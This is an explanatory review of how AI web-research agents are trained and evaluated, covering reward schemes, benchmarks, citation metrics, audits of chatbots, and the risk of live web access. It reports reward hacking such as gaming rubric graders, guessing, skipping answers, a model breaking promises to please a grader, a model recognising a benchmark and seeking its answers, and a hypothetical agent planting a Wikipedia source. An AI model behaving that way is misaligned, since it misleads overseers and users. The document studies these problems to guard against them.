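The grading has three stages. A program extracts whatever follows "The answer is:" in the final message and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the key. If it doesn't match, the program gives 0 to any answer longer than both 150 characters and 4.5 times the length of the key. This discourages long answers that cover several possibilities. A language model then decides whether the remaining answers mean the same as the key. A short hedged answer such as "Castleford, Wakefield or Leeds" would pass the length check,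 so the model's instructions include examples of hedged answers to reject.

Much of the work was filtering out unsuitable questions. Reflection dropped those that a model could answer without searching, possibly including the one about Henry Moore, and those that depended on pages its search tool couldn't reach. It also dropped questions where another answer fitted as well as the key, and questions that the judge graded inconsistently. Like Nakano and colleagues, it blocked pages that gave away the answers, which it found by looking for pages that contained both a question and its answer.

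To set the difficulty, Reflection compared a strong model with a weak one. It kept a question if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher, or if the weak model never succeeded. When the weak model does better, the answer key is often wrong in a plausible way. Even with these filters, most of the generated questions were too easy by the end of Beam's training.

### Right answers by the wrong route

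A model could answer the harder question correctly without finding the bronze, by guessing Henry Moore because he is a famous sculptor. Exact matching would give that episode full reward, which would make the same guess more likely next time.

Zhang and colleagues address this with citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR). A language model first splits the question into single facts: the bronze stands on the site, Moore made it, and he was born in Castleford. To get credit for a fact, the final response must name every person and thing in it and cite pages that support it. The fact must also connect to the final answer through other supported facts, so that the model being trained can't get credit for true statements about an unrelated sculptor.

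The share of facts that pass is then combined with the ordinary reward:

R = (1 − α)c + αcs

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the attempt's share of passing facts divided by the highest share in its group, and α is 0.3. A wrong answer gets zero reward, no matter how well it is cited.

Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct, but two of them support only half as many facts as the others. Exact matching would give all four the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. If the reward also counts supported facts, the four might receive 1, 0.85, 0.85 and 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies these small differences into advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if the less supported answers had been wrong.

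The table shows the effect on a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp, the test of difficult web searches. All the RL used a context of 64,000 tokens.

| Training | Tested with 64,000 tokens | Tested with 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Then RL on correct answers | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Then RL with CaRR instead | 17.9% | 24.8% |

RL on correct answers alone improved the model's performance at the length used in training but slightly reduced it at a longer length. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. The model trained this way searched less and less during training, while the CaRR model searched less at first and then more. Averaged over four tests at the longer length, CaRR beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 points with this model and by 8.0 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

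However, CaRR doesn't produce complete chains of evidence. On a set of BrowseComp questions that every version answered correctly, with about 10 facts each, the CaRR model supported and connected 5.2 facts on average. The model trained on correct answers averaged 4.0, down from 4.5 before RL.

The smaller model's BrowseComp score depended on the details of the reward. It fell from 17.5 to 15.1 percent when facts no longer had to connect to the answer. When wrong answers could also earn rubric credit, it fell to 13.3 percent, below the 14.1 percent it reached with imitation alone. CaRR needs questions that state all their conditions, which ordinary users' questions rarely do.

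### Guessing and not answering

Guessing works best when a question has few possible answers. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is rewarded half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. For this reason, *PaperSearchQA* excluded yes-or-no questions and tried to avoid wording that offered a short list of options.

Rewards that give partial credit can lead a model to stop answering some questions. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Search-R1 and varied its prompt, reward and algorithm. One of the rewards was F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Partway through training with F1, the model began to finish episodes without answering. It hadn't lost the ability to answer, because its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. But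 the reward penalized a missing answer no more than a wrong one. The researchers fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the model didn't search and another 0.1 if it didn't answer.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 as rebuilt, with PPO | 40.3% |
| No instruction to reason before acting | 42.2% |
| Same, with F1 reward | 39.1% |
| Same, with F1 reward and penalties | 42.9% |
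| No reasoning instruction, exact-match reward, REINFORCE | 43.7% |
| No reasoning instruction, F1 with penalties, REINFORCE | 44.2% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm that uses the reward directly, without a second network or a group average. It also led to fewer searches per question, 1.35 compared with 1.97 for PPO. GRPO scored 43.3 percent in the same comparison but was the least stable of the three.

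The penalties have the clearest effect in this study, since they stopped a visible collapse. The smaller differences are less convincing. The rebuilt Search-R1 scored 2.8 points below the published one with what should have been the same recipe, and the final version beats the published score by only about 1 point. The advice to drop explicit reasoning is also based on tests of small models from 2024 answering short factual questions. One of them began producing strings of empty reasoning markers before its training collapsed, which may not happen with a stronger model.

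Penalising a model for not answering also encourages it to guess. Under exact matching, a guess never scores worse than admitting failure, and with the penalty it always scores better. But a product should sometimes say that it couldn't find the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests of social bias, some questions didn't contain enough information, so the right answer was "unknown". Deep research got 63 percent of these right, compared with 97 percent for the older GPT-4o. The reward may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o1, which was also trained with RL, scored 96 percent.

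### Writing for the grader

For a question such as how to befriend crows, a developer can write a rubric with items like "recommends feeding them at a regular time" and give each item a weight. A language model grades the answer on every item, and the weighted average becomes the reward. Developers often add other terms to the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the rubric makes up half of the reward, format and citations 20 percent each, and use of search the remaining 10 percent.

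A model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing what the rubric's author wanted. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. After 600 training steps, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2 percent of groups, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones in those groups.

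A stricter grader helps, but the rubric can also be flawed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that strong graders reduced exploitation on medical and science questions but didn't end it. RL made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one such case, in which the rubric-based grader preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, so adding material was a good way to raise the score, and a standard line about consulting a doctor could earn credit for safety.

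Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, change the rubric as the model changes. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes some permanent rubric items from what it finds. During training, it reads a group of answers from the model being trained and adds items that reward useful new findings or penalise bad habits. For example, if the model being trained starts copying long passages to make its citations look accurate, a new item can penalise this. The software then removes any item on which all the answers score the same, since it can't help rank them, and keeps the items with the most varied scores.

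Searching before training to write the rubrics seems worthwhile. In a short trial with fixed rubrics, using one general rubric for all questions raised the average score on four report-writing tests only from 54.7 to 54.8. Rubrics written from the language model's memory raised it to 55.6, and rubrics written after a search raised it to 56.7. Updating the rubrics during training added up to 2 points more, a modest gain for the extra complexity, although it was still growing as training continued. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward in training didn't always mean a higher test score.

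Reflection tested its rubrics for loopholes before using them. For tasks such as writing business reports, it gave a model the rubric and had it look for ways to earn credit without doing the work. One judge then graded the result against the rubric, and another judged only whether it achieved the task's purpose. If they disagreed, the rubric probably had a loophole. During training, another judge looked for attempts to game the rubric or influence the grader, and any attempt it caught scored zero.

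These measures deal with particular tricks, but training may also teach a more general habit of working out what the grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. The habit is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

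The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late versions also followed the grader's preferences more in a wider set of 14 coding tests, which used harmless preferences such as a style of quotation mark.

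None of these tests involved browsing, and companies add safety training before they release a model. But deep research ran on an early version of o3, and its training included both answer keys and rubrics, so the result still seems relevant. Højmark and colleagues warn that a wider range of training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets as much reward as one that does the right thing for its own sake.

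### From short questions to reports

Most checkable questions have answers of a few words, but many users want a report. Shao and colleagues tested how well several models write reports on science, healthcare and general subjects.

| Model | Main training | Average of four report tests |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | Short questions | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | No further training | 31.9 |
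| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | Short questions | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu, 8 billion parameters | Imitation, short and long answers | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, 8 billion parameters | Then RL on long answers | 65.6 |

Search-R1's low score is weak evidence that the skill barely helps with reports. Search-R1 starts from an older model, and its training rewarded it for writing a few words and stopping. The other open models also lost points on one of the tests because they didn't cite sources.

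Zhang and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they tested the same model before and after RL on short questions. On a collection of doctoral-level research tasks, their 30-billion-parameter model's reports scored 37.5 after imitation, 39.3 after RL that rewarded correct answers, and 42.0 after RL with CaRR, which also rewards evidence. Training on short questions therefore improved the model's reports, and the gain was larger with CaRR.

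Training on reports still seems necessary. Shao and colleagues found that removing the long answers from DR Tulu's imitation data made its reports much worse, while removing the short answers hardly affected the reports. RL on long answers alone also raised DR Tulu's accuracy on short-answer questions from 58.0 to 61.3 percent.

DR Tulu's lead on reports may come partly from being tested with rubrics much like those it trained on. Shao's team also worked with medical experts on 47 questions about rare genetic diseases, which required evidence from databases, research papers and case reports. On these questions, systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts the experts expected, but DR Tulu was competitive on how well its sources supported its claims.

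## Testing whether answers are correct and supported by their sources

A rubric score or a rater's preference combines several qualities of an answer into one number. A developer has to measure at least four of these qualities separately to find out what a browsing model gets wrong.

| Question | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Is the answer true? | Share of answers that match a known answer, or share of claims that a fact-checker confirms |
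| Do the sources support it? | Citation recall and precision |
| Are the sources reliable? | Share of cited sources that raters consider trustworthy on the subject |
| Does the model decline when it should? | Share of questions it attempts, and share of those attempts that are good |

Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A claim can be false even when its source supports it, and a model can recall the right passport rule from its training data but link to a page that doesn't mention it.

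### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that the cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a browsing model answers the crow question with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Cited page | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed crows at the same time every day | Guide to feeding crows | Yes |
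| Same claim | Article about pigeons | No |
| Unsalted peanuts are a good food | Guide to feeding crows | Yes |
| Same claim | Wildlife charity's advice | Yes |
| Crows remember people's faces | Article on how crows recognise each other | No |
| Most crows bring a gift within a month | None | No citation |

The citations support two of the four claims, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations are sound, so precision is 60 percent. Removing the pigeon article would raise only precision, to 75 percent, while removing the claim about gifts would raise only recall, to 67 percent.

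Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. The claim that crows remember people's faces is true although its source is irrelevant, and the feeding guide could be wrong about peanuts. The measures don't test usefulness either. An answer that only copied one sentence and linked to its source would score 100 percent on both.

The scores depend on how the tester splits an answer into claims. "Feed them unsalted peanuts at the same time every day" could count as one claim or two. Some claims need two passages to support them, such as one for each half of a comparison. A grader who judged each passage separately would reject both. Results from two tests are comparable only if both tests use the same rules for such cases.

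### How WebGPT did

Nakano and colleagues tested their best model, which picked each answer from 64 attempts, in two ways on ELI5 questions. In the first, contractors compared its answers with ones that the human demonstrators had written using the same browser. The contractors followed the detailed procedure from the reward model's training and preferred the model's answer 56 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. A model trained only to imitate the demonstrators shouldn't be preferred more than 50 percent of the time, so Nakano and colleagues took the result as a sign that human feedback was essential. They conceded that such a model might still beat the demonstrators by being more consistent.

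The second comparison was with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Nakano and colleagues removed the model's citations, because Reddit answers seldom have any, and hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions. They preferred the model's answer 69 percent of the time. The best earlier system's answers were preferred 23 percent of the time over the same kind of answer.

Nakano and colleagues put more trust in the 56 percent than in the 69 percent from the comparison with Reddit answers. The answers in that comparison were shown without references, so the contractors had to check facts with a search engine, which is difficult. The two kinds of answer also differed in style, so contractors could often guess which was which. People go to the Reddit forum for original, simple explanations, whereas the contractors were judging accuracy, coherence and usefulness. Many questions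 on the forum also get only a few low-effort replies.

Nakano and colleagues used TruthfulQA to measure how often WebGPT was right, which neither comparison does. TruthfulQA is a collection of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Of WebGPT's answers, 75 percent were true, and 54 percent were both true and informative. The remaining true answers, about a fifth of the total, told the reader nothing useful.

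The combined figure matters because "I have no comment" counts as true. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49 percent of the questions when its prompt encouraged it to be helpful and careful, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences. This accidentally left about 3 percent of the answers empty, and those counted as true too. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and make people angry. But in another answer, it relied on a poor source and wrote that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

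Nakano and colleagues suspect these lapses occurred because ELI5 questions are rarely designed to mislead, so the model had little practice avoiding bad sources. They did not directly measure how often the model made things up, because contractors found subtle fabrications hard to spot. The false statements they noticed were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

In a small test of leading questions, the researchers recorded whether each answer was accurate and whether it accepted or rejected the false belief. They marked an answer inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims. Questions that assumed a false belief tended to draw more inaccurate answers, but the wording didn't clearly affect how often the models rejected the belief. These results can differ because an answer can correctly deny that the moon landing was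 faked and still get several details wrong. Larger models rejected the false beliefs more often.

An answer can have faults even if it contains no false statements. When Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?", 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only 4 focused on another named culture. Each of those answers could be accurate and well sourced, yet a reader in Vietnam would learn little about local weddings.

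### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues measured how often raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. GopherCite's best versions gave such answers to 80 percent of short factual questions and 67 percent of ELI5 questions. The raters approved only 83.5 percent of the short answers that people had prepared with supporting Wikipedia paragraphs, so GopherCite had little room to improve on its 80 percent.

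These questions were easier than the full collections. Menick and colleagues kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, and such questions tend to be better posed. On the short questions, quoting the first sentence of the right Wikipedia article as evidence for the known answer satisfied raters 19 percent of the time. The samples were small, which leaves a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

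The GopherCite model produces an answer to every question, so Menick and colleagues added a rule outside the model for declining. If the reward model's score for the best answer falls below a threshold, the user sees "I don't know" instead. When they set the threshold so that the system answered about 70 percent of questions, the share of its answers that were good rose to 90 percent for short questions and 80 percent for ELI5. The reward model's score worked better for deciding when to decline than the probability the answering model assigned to its own answer.

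| Per 100 questions | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short questions, 70 attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70 attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On short questions, declining prevents 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 (17/13) times as much harm as a good answer does good. On ELI5, it prevents 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones, so the ratio only has to be about 0.6. A developer might reasonably set a stricter threshold for medical questions than for film trivia.

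The threshold probably does little to prevent answers that are supported but false, because the reward model learned from raters who accepted such answers. GopherCite's "wings" answer about Red Bull is one example. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite also replied "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted the quotation as support, although it describes a fictional world.

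Both questions come from TruthfulQA. On that benchmark, 22.2 percent of GopherCite's answers were true and informative, compared with 21.2 percent of Gopher's, which included no quotations. Adding evidence made the answers easier to check but no more truthful. WebGPT scored 54 percent, but with different raters and a different procedure, so the gap suggests but doesn't establish that WebGPT is more truthful than GopherCite. One possible reason for the gap is that WebGPT's contractors rated how trustworthy each source was, while GopherCite used whatever Google returned.

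Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved websites would solve this. Even Wikipedia contains errors, and no list could cover every subject people ask about.

### Hard searches with short answers

The best-known test of browsing since then is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes its design. People wrote 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science, politics and entertainment, aiming for answers that are hard to find but short and easy to verify. They confirmed that existing models at the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of deep research, couldn't answer them.

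Models can now answer most of BrowseComp's questions. According to Anthropic's system cards, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73 percent working alone and 86.57 percent with several copies working together, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.01 and 82.07 percent in the same two setups. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so BrowseComp is no longer a good way to tell the best systems apart.

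A high score means that a model can keep searching until it finds an obscure fact. The test covers only the final answer, so a model can score well even if its citations have gaps like those in Zhang and colleagues' chains of evidence.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses only 120 of the 1,266 questions, 60 for development and 60 for validation, because running them all is expensive. The smaller sample makes the results much less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,266 questions and 6.5 with 60, so two systems that differ by five points on 60 questions may be equally good.

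Scores on the live web also depend on the search engine, which can change from week to week. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the web with a fixed set of documents that people have checked, some containing the evidence and others only looking relevant. Every system searches the same documents, so a developer can change only the search engine or only the model and see which one caused a failure. However, a small collection is easier to search, which is partly why *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) introduces a version with tens of millions of Wikipedia documents.

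### When the answers are online

*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* gives another reason to move away from the original BrowseComp. The benchmark's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and published logs, where a browsing model can find them. Nakano and colleagues blocked copies of Reddit answers to prevent a similar problem, but a test becomes harder to protect as more people use and discuss it.

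Anthropic corrected its scores for leaked answers. After improving its method for detecting unintended solutions, the company found 3 more in Opus 4.6's best single-model run and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In the run with several copies of the model, it flagged 11, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. Opus 4.6 still got 8 of the 11 right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of its own 11 right. Counting leaks therefore overstates their effect, because a model that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question without the leak.

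Both cards link to a separate Anthropic account of evaluation awareness on BrowseComp, in which a Claude model recognised the test it was taking. This makes leaked answers a more serious problem, because a model that has identified the test can deliberately look for its answer key rather than only finding answers by accident.

How often this happens on other tests varies widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran the search model Tongyi DeepResearch on six collections of medical questions and recorded every page it saw. They looked for search results that pointed to the test itself, pages with the question or its original context, and pages with both the question and its answer. MedMCQA, an older collection, was the worst affected, with the model coming across a leaked answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24 percent). On MedXpertQA,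 a newer one, it did so for 23 of 2,450 (about 1 percent).

On MedMCQA, the model was 97.5 percent accurate when it found a leaked answer and 84.4 percent accurate when it found only pages about the test. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaks would have raised the overall score by about 3 points (0.24 × 13). Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 percent across their tests. Finding the question without its answer didn't seem to help. Accuracy on those questions was only 61.7 percent, perhaps because the model tends to search for the wording of difficult questions.

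Exposure to leaked answers also varies by system. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another of the collections. Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers for under 3 percent of the questions in the whole collection. Leaked answers may therefore badly inflate one product's score without having much effect on another's.

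Wang and colleagues recommend testing inside an isolated copy of the web, publishing the model's searches so that others can look for leaks, and keeping questions private or generating new ones. But an isolated web doesn't stop a model from remembering an answer from its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) concerns whether search models really search or only verify what they already know.

### Reports and missing evidence

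Long reports are harder to test because they have no single correct answer. Testers can use rubrics to check for the expected points, and can measure citation recall and precision claim by claim. But even a low error rate matters in a long report. If each of a report's 40 claims has a 98 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the report has no errors is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent.

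A report can also be accurate and fully cited yet leave out most of the relevant evidence. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for scientific literature searches. The researchers wrote a short description of the problem addressed by each of 476 computer-science papers, leaving out the solution. A model then had to find up to ten earlier papers that would help solve the problem. It could see only work published at least three months before the original paper, so it couldn't look up the solution. The researchers compared its list with the earlier work that the original paper had cited and built on.

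| Model | Share of relevant papers found | Found at least one | Found at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | 72.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.5% | 60.3% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 55.9% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.0% | 52.1% | 10.4% |

The percentages for finding three papers exclude problems with fewer than three relevant papers. Even Opus 5 found at least five relevant papers for only 6.7 percent of the problems that had at least five.

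Ding and colleagues recorded every search result, so they could see where relevant papers were lost. Most never appeared in the results, and models lost fewer by leaving them off the list or ranking them badly. Searching more wasn't enough to fix this. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 35 search and reading calls per problem, compared with 21 for Opus 5, and found fewer relevant papers.

These scores probably understate how useful the searches were, because a different set of papers might have led to an equally good solution but would have earned no credit. The scoring also relied on language models to classify citations as relevant. Still, the results suggest that a literature review shouldn't be judged by whether it contains a few good references, since finding one relevant paper is much easier than finding most of them.

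### Audits of assistants in use

Audits test the product people use, whereas benchmarks usually test a model with settings its developer chose. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, describes the largest audit of news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages.

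Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a point of view that the source doesn't contain). For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues, or significant issues. A sourcing issue could be a claim that the cited page didn't support, a missing source, or a source that nobody could check.

Reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by inaccuracies at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. If minor issues are included, 81 percent of answers had a problem, which suggests that the reviewers were strict.

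| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini had a large effect on the headline figure; the other three assistants averaged about 34 percent. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini gave an answer that failed almost every criterion. It presented a satirical Radio France segment as evidence, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

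The rate of problems also varied by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, reviewers found significant issues in 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was changing quickly, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 shared and local questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in an earlier BBC study. GopherCite's results suggest that declining more often could have removed some of the worst answers, but also some good ones.

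The audit has some limits. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Ordinary users seldom add such a request, and it may have led to forced or invented attributions. The reviewers knew the subject well, but they worked for organisations with an interest in how assistants use their journalism. The products have also changed since the audit. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent between the two studies.

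The EBU hoped to repeat the research regularly, according to its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures are now a poor guide to any particular assistant's current error rate.

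More recent audits are smaller, and their results are mixed. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Repeating the questions also showed that some answers changed from day to day, which a single round of testing like the EBU's would miss.

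Two tests from August 2026 seem to conflict on how well AI models handle false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using questions about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked these and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims and treated fake images circulating online as real, even after Full Fact had published fact checks of them. The choice of claims may explain the difference, since a model can usually find more debunking of established propaganda.

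Errors about everyday matters can be costly. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries. Such insurance is legally required only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed.

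### Whether users check

Nakano and colleagues worried that citations, which are meant to help readers catch errors, could make them less likely to do so. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. People already tend to trust automated systems too much, so they might rely on WebGPT even for the unusual questions where it made more mistakes than a person would.

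Many people seem willing to trust such answers. In a separate BBC survey cited by the EBU and BBC, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that trust in an answer depends on the news brands it cites. If so, an assistant makes an invented claim more convincing by attributing it to a respected broadcaster.

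*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative UK study that the polling company Ipsos carried out for a publishers' association. Only 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response they were shown. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI summary and 37 percent for Google's AI Mode, which answers in a chat. An AI summary also made people 18 percent less likely to click through to a source.

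These numbers come from what people said they would do, and the publishers who commissioned the study lose money when readers don't click. Not clicking can also be sensible if little depends on the answer. But someone who clicks may open the article out of interest and never look for the claim, so the share of users who compare an answer with its source is probably lower than 26 percent.

The way a product displays its evidence may help users check its answers. Menick and colleagues note that LaMDA showed only a web address, so users had to find the relevant passage themselves. GopherCite put a short quotation beside each answer, so readers could judge the support without leaving the page, but they couldn't tell from the quotation what the model had left out.

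## Keeping training and testing from affecting the real web

WebGPT had live access to the web during both training and use. This let it find current pages, but an unfinished model was also sending requests to real sites. Nakano and colleagues considered the risks if such a model could do more than read.

### How a reward could lead to a false source

The WebGPT paper gives the example of a model with access to forms, which could edit a Wikipedia article to support a claim, then cite the article as a reliable-looking source. WebGPT's check on quotations wouldn't catch this, because the passage would be on the page. Raters would see a Wikipedia sentence that supported the claim, and a reward model trained on their judgements would probably give the answer a high score.

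The contractors who recorded demonstrations had no reason to edit Wikipedia, so imitating them wouldn't teach the model to do it. But Nakano and colleagues thought RL would probably reinforce such edits if the model ever made one by chance. The largest WebGPT model took about 1.2 million steps over its 18 rounds of RL, so even an action with a one-in-a-million chance at each step would have had about a 70 percent chance of happening at least once. Best-of-n could also pick an answer with a planted source, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to plant another.

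Basing the reward on a known answer removes some of the model's incentive to plant web pages. The incentive returns when the reward also counts citations, as Zhang and colleagues' does, because a planted page could supply a missing link in the chain of evidence.

Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low. Its browser could only send queries to Bing and follow links that already existed on the web, so the model had no direct way to edit a web page. They acknowledged that a capable enough system might get around these limits, but thought WebGPT was far from being able to.

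That last point stops being reassuring as models improve. Nakano and colleagues therefore argued that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, "even at train time". They also suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early, but didn't design one. A team could, for example, put a working edit button in a private copy of Wikipedia and stop training if the model used it to create a source.

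### From a stored copy to full access

Developers can choose how much of the real web a model reaches. The table starts with the least exposure.

| Environment | What the model can affect | What it loses in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy of the web | Nothing outside the developer's systems | Recent pages, pages nobody saved and, usually, working forms |
| Simulated search engine | Nothing outside, if the simulator runs locally | Real search results, because a language model writes them |
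| Live web, reading only | Search engines and sites that receive its requests | Practice with forms and accounts |
| Live web, full access | Anything a visitor or account holder could change | Nothing |

A stored copy has practical advantages besides safety. The model searches the same pages on every attempt at a question, so a developer can repeat an experiment. The developer can also remove leaked answers before a test. Search-R1, for example, trained its models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. But a model trained on a stored copy can't practise finding this week's news, and it can practise recovering when a site is down only if the developer builds such failures into the copy.

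A simulated search engine needs no collection of pages. ZeroSearch, which Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, fine-tunes a language model to act as the search engine. The simulator can invent facts, and its results may be tidier than real ones, so the browsing model could learn to trust text it should check.

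Reading the live web is much safer than writing to it, but it can still have side effects. Some sites change a record when a visitor opens a link, such as one that cancels a subscription. A model that can write its own web addresses can also send information to a site by putting it in the address. WebGPT could only follow existing links, but the browsing tools in some later systems accept any address. Thousands of training episodes can also put a noticeable load on a small site.

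Full access to the web is the most realistic setting for learning to fill in forms and buy things, but any mistake the model makes in training then happens on a real site. Developers can avoid this by building private websites, like the ten that Chung and colleagues built for testing. This protects other people's sites during training, but the model can still learn bad habits. If it earned reward by editing a private encyclopedia, it might later try to edit the real one.

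### Training on stored pages and testing on live ones

A stored copy is useful only if what the model learns there carries over to the live web. To check this, Coelho and colleagues trained two small models on a snapshot of ClueWeb22, a large research collection of web pages, then tested them with a live web search service. In training, the models first learned to imitate about 6,300 successful episodes from GPT-4.1-mini, then went through RL on 10,000 questions generated from ClueWeb22.

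| Model | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 43.9% | 55.2% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 59.8% | 64.1% | 71.3% |

The figures are average scores on seven question sets, including HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The gains are large, and most of them don't depend on the method Coelho and colleagues were mainly studying, which returns a question to the pool when all attempts at it succeed or all fail. Without it, ordinary GRPO still reached 64.9 percent with the smaller model and 68.7 percent with the larger one.

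However, the researchers didn't train a matching model on live search, so their results can't show how much using a stored copy reduced performance. Their models also received passages directly from the search tool and never opened a page. Most of the test questions concern settled facts, so using a collection that is a few years old is hardly a handicap.

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues compared agents trained in local search environments with agents trained on live search. They built the local environments for general web questions, finance and science. They call these environments simulated, but the documents come from existing collections and the web, not from a model imitating a search engine.

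| Measure | Live search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
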